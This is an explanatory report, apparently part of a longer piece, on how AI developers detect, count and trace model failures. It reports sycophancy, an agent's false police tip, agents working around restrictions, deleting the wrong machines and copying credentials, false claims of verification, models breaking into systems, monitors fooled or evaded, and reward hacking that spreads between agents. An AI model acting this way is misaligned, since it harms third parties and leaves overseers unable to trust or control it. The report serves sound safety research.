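| A server runs out of memory | The server returns an error code | A bug in the server's code makes the answers worse |
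| An agent asks for a file that does not exist | The tool returns an error message | The agent deletes the wrong file |
| An agent's new code fails a test | The test program reports the failure | The agent rewrites the test so that faulty code passes |

Server bugs can be silent, as several at Anthropic were in 2025. Alarms can also go off when nothing is wrong. Agents often try a command, read the error message and correct themselves, so a high count of failed tool calls may mean only that the agents are working on something difficult.

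### The update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

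In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally did well on the standard sets of questions, including those about behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no test measured directly. OpenAI went with the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

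The trial was a poor test for this fault because users' approval had also helped to shape the model. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so this score probably made the model more flattering. The trial then measured the same preference, and a larger trial would only have measured it more precisely.

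OpenAI's early view was that several changes had combined to produce the problem, so the buttons may not be the only cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about a day.

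Three days is a short time to recognise a fault that no machine could detect, but this one affected the model's general manner, and a very large number of people encountered it at once. A fault that appeared in one conversation in 10,000 would still affect 50,000 people a week if each user had one conversation a week, but their complaints would be much harder to pick out.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, with a "personality bug" in place of the outage. The comparison fits the thoroughness of the account better than it fits how the fault was discovered. Software can detect within seconds that a website has stopped responding, but OpenAI needed people's reactions to learn that ChatGPT had become overly flattering.

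### Do users complain about the worst conversations?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Who's in Charge?*, a paper from Anthropic and academic researchers. They searched 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could undermine the user's own judgement. To protect users' privacy, a language model read and graded the conversations, and the researchers analysed the results.

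| What the conversation could distort | Example | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's theory that other people are persecuting them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares that a user's partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a message to the partner, and the user sends it word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each kind.

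Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with greater disempowerment potential. The share fell below average when the conversation showed that users had already acted on Claude's judgement or sent a message it had written, which they sometimes regretted. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to be acting on it, perhaps because people who still hold a belief see no reason to complain about where they got it.

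The grades describe the harm a conversation might do, and a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. The users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, failing to count harmful conversations because users don't mark them down distorts the ranking more than losing crash reports at random, which barely changes it. If Anthropic ranked Claude's failures by thumbs-down, some of the most harmful conversations would rank below ordinary ones.

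### A false tip to the police

When a model acts as an agent, its mistakes can affect people who have never used it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website had not described the killer.

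Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists the model's prohibitions from the company's report. The model was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but a simple program that checked each action against the list would probably have allowed it, because the model only typed text into a public form and pressed a button.

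The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the website's records, correctly marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though 81 days had actually passed between the tip and the call from Anthropic. Marking the tip as spam did not alert Anthropic, because no channel like crash reporting connects a website to the maker of an agent that misuses it.

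The tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four categories:

- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of the tool that fetches web pages.

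Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such a restriction often produces an error message, but the message goes to the agent, which may treat it as another obstacle. Nobody else learns of the error unless someone reads the log.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far did very little harm. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

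### Classifiers that read what a model does

The most direct substitute for a crash signal is a classifier, a program that checks a conversation or proposed action for problems. Many classifiers are language models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

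*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two error rates for a classifier that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose that one action in 10,000 goes too far. Among a million actions:

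| | Actions | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes too far | 100 | 83 | 17 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | about 4,000 | about 995,900 |

Only about one in 49 of the classifier's alarms would be correct, but almost every crash report records a real failure, even if the stack trace points to the wrong cause. A team that counted alarms the way Microsoft counts crash reports would mostly be counting the classifier's mistakes, so each alarm needs a second check.

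Anthropic had a chance to test its detectors on real failures after Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reports how its present detectors would have done on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

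| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks, as released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for the coding agent's actions | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

Three incidents are too few to establish a miss rate. A detector that misses 60% of such incidents would still catch all three about 6% of the time. The reasoning monitors missed one incident because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded them that nobody was being harmed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real.

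### Clusters, reactions and internal signals

A classifier is built to detect problems that its makers have thought of. Clustering can find others, much as Windows Error Reporting (WER) sorts crashes into buckets before anyone knows their causes. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this with conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones and has a model title each group. Anthropic's staff can then browse the groups without reading anyone's conversations.

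Clio once exposed a network of accounts that were using Claude to mass-produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked suspicious. But Clio leaves out groups with too few users, since a small group might identify somebody, and this hides any failure that has affected only a few people.

Users' reactions contain information that their ratings leave out. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes models that read real conversations and look for subtle signs that an answer did not help, even if the user was unaware of a problem. A teacher who asks the same question three times in different words has probably not received a useful answer, whether or not they press thumbs-down. The method should have more trouble detecting sycophancy, because the user may be pleased with the answer.

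Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation. In reward hacking, a model earns a good score without doing the task properly, as when an agent rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire built probes to detect the signal. These are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. A probe can run while the model is working and takes much less computation than having a second model read everything. It can flag the agent that rewrote the test even though the test program reports no failure.

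### Training a model to admit its faults

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an attempt to get a report from the model itself. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. Training scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the main answer's score, so a model that cheated on a test is not penalized for admitting it.

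The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of its failures that it did not confess is higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have hidden or overlooked 22% of its failures.

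A model can confess only to faults it recognises, so it will not report a miscalculated average of 62 if it takes the figure to be correct. It is also unsafe to rely on a model's account of itself without this training. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, the model's answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies.

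### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

Since every detector misses something, companies combine them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of models. Probes on the model's internal activity come first, followed by a model that reviews the agents' work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People handle the response. Even a good classifier produces many false alarms, so it makes sense to start with the checks that use the fewest resources and leave fewer cases for the more demanding ones.

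OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents can show only whether the system would catch failures that somebody has already found. An audit can reveal others, but finding rare ones takes a very large audit. If auditors read 3,000 random transcripts that raised no alarm and find no failures, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Ten million such transcripts could still contain up to 10,000 failures at that rate.

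*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), a report by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July 2026. Two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing the system and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its most advanced.

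A capable model might also hide a failure deliberately, which a crashing program cannot do. OpenAI's account therefore covers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors or disguise their actions.

### Searching old logs

AI systems leave better evidence than ordinary software in one respect. Most crashes reported to WER left only a label, while an agent's transcript can contain everything it read, every command it ran and much of its reasoning, in words that people and other models can understand. A company that keeps the transcripts can search them months later for a kind of failure that nobody had in mind at the time.

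Anthropic found the break-ins by searching transcripts of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and in August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered that the agent had missed some. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

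The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic considers the cases it published in October much less severe.

A search on this scale would have been impossible if people had needed to read the transcripts. It also allowed Anthropic to correct its own explanation. Based on Claude's written reasoning, the company had said in July that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on until the evidence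 was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The search could also start from web addresses, which a model leaves in its log when it reaches the internet. Flattery leaves no similar trace, so to find it in old conversations, a model has to read each one and judge whether the praise was deserved. Any mistakes it makes carry over into the count.

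## Are AI failures common enough to count, and do a few causes dominate?

The largest chatbots have so many users that even very rare failures happen often enough for their makers to count. It is much less clear whether a few causes produce most of them.

### How rare behaviour adds up

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

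| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each sign, asked clinicians to review them and used a detection system to flag matching conversations. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them considerably. False alarms could also inflate them. If the system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be false alarms.

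The table counts people in distress, who may have been just as distressed without ChatGPT. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of health records at one large medical centre that linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved a first episode of psychosis. This link doesn't establish that chatbots made the symptoms worse.

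ChatGPT fails when it responds badly to someone in distress. In 2025 OpenAI said that an update had cut such responses by 65% to 80%, but did not say how common they had been. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raises the number of weekly users to 900 million and describes new tests with simulated conversations, but gives no new estimate of how many are in distress.

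OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), forecasts that 0.02% of the new model's responses in ChatGPT will break the company's rules on mental health, down from 0.03% for the previous model. That is 200,000 responses in every billion, before any other safeguards block them.

A count of 100 failures has a typical random error of about 10%, which is accurate enough for a rough ranking. At a failure rate of 0.02%, OpenAI would expect 100 failures in 500,000 responses, while a school whose chatbot gives 10,000 responses a year would expect two. Makers of popular models can therefore count failures that most of their customers rarely see.

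### Forecasting failures from a small test

Developers would prefer to find these failures before release, but at that stage they can test only a tiny fraction of the queries that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a small test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

An ordinary test runs each query once and checks the answer. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful answer. They can run the same query many times, or calculate the chance of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens.

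Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. If the test has 1,000 queries, the highest probability is an estimate of Q(1,000) and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten queries with the highest probabilities, then use the formula for much larger values of n.

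Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-worst has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst has a chance of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) falls from 6 to 4 as n grows tenfold. Each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds again:

| n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
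| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If users send 100,000 queries like those in the test, the worst one should have about a one-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer, although no test query came close to that. Together, the 100,000 queries have about a one-in-ten chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The ten worst queries account for just over half of that risk, and the 100 worst for about 90%.

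To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk for the single worst query, across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, were too low 72% of the time.

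A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error for the worst query was larger still, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Large errors occurred mostly when both the forecast and the true probability were tiny.

The method also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of the queries people will send after release. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, as it will if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) suggests that the choice of queries matters a lot. In its tests of twelve models, the estimated chance that a model would use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with the kind of prompt.

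Measuring small probabilities also takes many samples. If a query fails once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures in 500 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then correcting for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

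### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-5.6 using a more direct method, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next response, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of responses that show each kind. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

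The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The high correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and forecasts can get that broad order right while missing each rate by a factor of three.

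A harder baseline for the simulation to beat is the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than this baseline for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better overall. But it did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, which are the ones a maker most needs to know about.

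The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

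Replaying a sample of conversations can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has a 90% chance of missing it, yet a billion real conversations would produce it about 100 times. The method also replaces only one response at a time, so it may miss problems that build up as the user and the model react to each other.

### Types of failure are not causes

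Ballmer could say that 1% of bugs caused half of all errors because Windows Error Reporting (WER) sorts reports by their likely cause. Researchers who study AI failures usually sort them by what went wrong. A well-known example is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems in which several agents work together. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it examined more than 1,600 records of such systems at work, from seven software frameworks, and identified 14 types of failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three groups into which they fall:

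- flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles;
- breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting goals;
- inadequate checking of the results.

Even exact counts for the 14 types would not show whether a few causes dominate. Suppose an agent did not check its work in 60 of 100 failures. All 60 could come from one sentence in the instructions that tells agents to finish quickly, or from 60 unrelated gaps in the model's abilities. Rewriting that sentence would prevent all 60 failures in the first case and perhaps none in the second. How concentrated the failures appear also depends on how finely researchers divide the types. If WER had sorted its reports only into crashes, hangs and blue screens, three types would have covered nearly all of them, but programmers could not have told from the type what to fix.

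A failure may also have more than one cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes may interact. The label counts can then add up to more than the number of failures, and removing one cause may prevent all, some or none of the failures with its label.

Failures that look different can also share a cause. The GPT-5.6 report describes three incidents inside OpenAI. In one, an agent could not find the three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. In another, an agent copied login credentials that nobody had authorised it to use. In the third, an agent wrote that it had verified an equation when it had not. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding generally comes from a mixture of overeagerness to finish the task and treating anything not explicitly forbidden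 as allowed. If so, two tendencies cause most of it, which would be an extreme skew. But the report doesn't count how many failures each tendency causes, and "overeagerness" may cover many separate habits that the model learned in training.

Calculator hacking is more like a bug in ordinary software. It is one specific behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, was common enough in GPT-5.4 to count, and did not appear in the simulation of GPT-5.6. OpenAI could rank it against other failures without knowing its cause. Most of the other categories in OpenAI's forecasts, such as harassment or sexual content, are much broader, and each could have many causes.

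Jones and colleagues did find a skew, with much of the risk coming from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful answer. But a query is an input, not the underlying fault, just as the empty class is only the input that crashes the school program. The ten worst queries might all expose the same weakness in the model, or they might expose ten different ones.

None of these works includes a table like WER's for the Office preview, which shows how few buckets held half of the reports. A similar skew is plausible for AI because people use chatbots for some tasks far more than others, so a weakness in a common task will cause more failures than an equal weakness in a rare one. But the argument from branching code for how large the skew should be in ordinary software doesn't directly apply to a model whose behaviour comes from billions of weights.

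### New models and new uses

A count of failures helps decide what to fix only while the software and its use stay roughly the same. OpenAI published its safety report for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and the one for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, 56 days later. For ChatGPT, 56 days is long enough to count common failures. But a company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day would complete 56,000 tasks in that time, and would have a 57% chance of never seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks.

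A new model can also change the rates abruptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Old counts are still useful, because assuming unchanged rates predicted GPT-5.4's failures about as well as the simulation did. Many rates must therefore have changed little from one model to the next.

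Measurement methods change too. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. Microsoft had a similar problem when Vista reported more kinds of failure than Windows XP did.

The way people use a model can change even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between successive models. Part of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, so we can't attribute all of it to users. They also repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose modestly, from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, even though the conversations were two or three years old.

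Those tests covered ordinary chat. When a model gains new abilities, people give it work that old conversations don't contain. OpenAI added always-on agents based on Astra less than four weeks after releasing the model. Replaying old chats would be a poor way to estimate how often such agents fail. Reliability theory for ordinary software has the same weakness, because its limit on the failure rate holds only while usage patterns stay stable.

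### When one agent's failure leads to another's

The forecasts also treat each response as a separate event, but agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that these interactions can make existing failures more common and create new ones.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured one such effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at passing a particular test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at passing the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could also read a file showing their teammates' code and whether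 the system had accepted it.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI model, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is far too large to be chance. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. Both probably contributed, because agents copied accepted cheats most often but also copied many rejected ones.

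Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. In this experiment, at least, one sentence caused most of the failures, just as one bug can cause most of a program's crashes.

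Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Cheating also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on one small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often outbreaks of cheating begin in ordinary use.

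When failures do spread between agents, testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate the rate. A maker who tested Luna alone would expect 7% of agents to cheat, but in a team with one accepted cheat, nearly all the agents might cheat. Counts also become less reliable. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents cheat. If they act independently, a maker should see about 100 cheats, give or take 10. If they work in teams of 16 and cheating always spreads to the whole team, the average is still 100, but the count typically varies by 40. One week's count could easily be twice the next week's with no change in the model.

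A developer of AI agents could count both the agents that cheated and the teams in which cheating occurred, much as Mozilla counts both crash reports and installations. If 16 agents in one team cheated after seeing the same accepted example, the developer would record 16 failures but one affected team.

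## Can an AI failure be traced to something that can be changed?

Engineers can trace some AI failures to ordinary code or to a sentence in the model's instructions, and they fix these much as they would fix a crash. Failures that come from the model's weights are harder to trace, because nobody can find the mistake by reading the weights. The table lists the main sources of AI failures.

| Place | Example of a cause | What engineers can change |
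|---|---|---|
| Serving software, which runs the model for users | A bug discards the most likely token | The code |
| System prompt | A sentence demands answers that are too short | The sentence |
| Tools | A search tool returns last year's marks | The tool |
| Training data | Many examples contain the same wrong method | The examples, followed by new training |
| Reward signal | The score favours answers that users like, even wrong ones | The scoring, followed by new training |
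| The weights as a whole | The model is poor at long arithmetic for no single reason | Nothing specific, though more training may help |

One failure can have causes in several of these places. Suppose a chatbot averages last year's marks because a tool returned the wrong file and the model didn't notice the date. Repairing the tool would prevent the failure, but so would training the model to check dates. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that replays such failures where it can, changing the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If the replays don't isolate a cause, the system can record the cause as unknown. These steps keep a company from training its model to work around a broken tool.

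### Why the weights contain no faulty line

When the school program crashes, the stack trace shows which functions were active. A language model has no comparable division between active and inactive parts, because it uses billions of weights to calculate each token, and largely the same ones whether it is adding marks or translating a letter.

In the earlier example, a chatbot gave most teachers the correct average of 67 but told about three in a hundred that it was 62. If two teachers asked the same question and got different answers, complete records of the two calculations would be identical until the random choice of a token. Engineers could make 62 less likely by adjusting the weights, but those weights also affect other answers. A programmer who rewrites `average` can look up which functions call it, but there is no similar list of the answers that depend on a given weight.

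### Three bugs that made Claude worse

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs, all in the software that runs the models.

| Bug | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
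| Corrupted output | A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely | Some requests to Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 25–28, and to Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 |
| Compiler | The software sometimes discarded the most likely token | Some requests to Haiku 3.5 from August 25 to September 4, and probably some to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The corrupted-output bug could leave obvious signs, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The routing bug was less obvious. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could have a poor session while a colleague noticed nothing.

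The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip, in this case Google's TPU. The compiler converted some 16-bit numbers to 32-bit numbers for speed. As a result, different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped.

In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for missing tokens. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of selecting the most likely tokens. The symptoms depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

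Such a bug can greatly change an answer without changing the weights. In the class-average example, discarding "67" leaves options that together had only 5% of the probability. Rescaling them to total 100% raises the chance of "62" from 3% to 3/5, or 60%.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem because they were not sensitive enough and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company describing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints jumped on August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes.

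Anthropic announced on September 12, in its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had identified the causes. The engineers made ordinary fixes. They corrected the routing, undid the wrong setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. InfoQ quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. A unit test can check that the code keeps the most likely token without judging the quality of Claude's answers, although it could still miss an intermittent bug.

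In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released code meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Engineers fixed it on April 10.
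- On April 16, it added limits to the system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in final answers. It removed them on April 20.

Only the repeated deletion was a bug in code. It had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and it took engineers over a week to find. The other two changes worked as written but made the answers worse than Anthropic had expected.

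To measure the effect of the prompt, engineers removed lines from it and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, which a small test can easily miss. If the success rates were 70% and 67%, engineers would have to run each version on about 1,900 tasks for the difference to be twice its typical random error, assuming independent results.

In both years, the causes included recent changes that engineers could undo. A failure that a model learned in training may have no such cause.

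### Which step went wrong?

An agent's log divides its work into steps, so researchers have tried to identify the step that caused a failure. This is difficult because an early bad decision, like a memory error in ordinary software, may not cause a visible problem until many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the same agent and step from the logs.

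Results on this collection, called Who&When, have since improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added a method that maps which steps used the results of earlier ones.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best methods of Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
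| Claude Opus 5, short logs, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5, long logs, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 82% | 36% |
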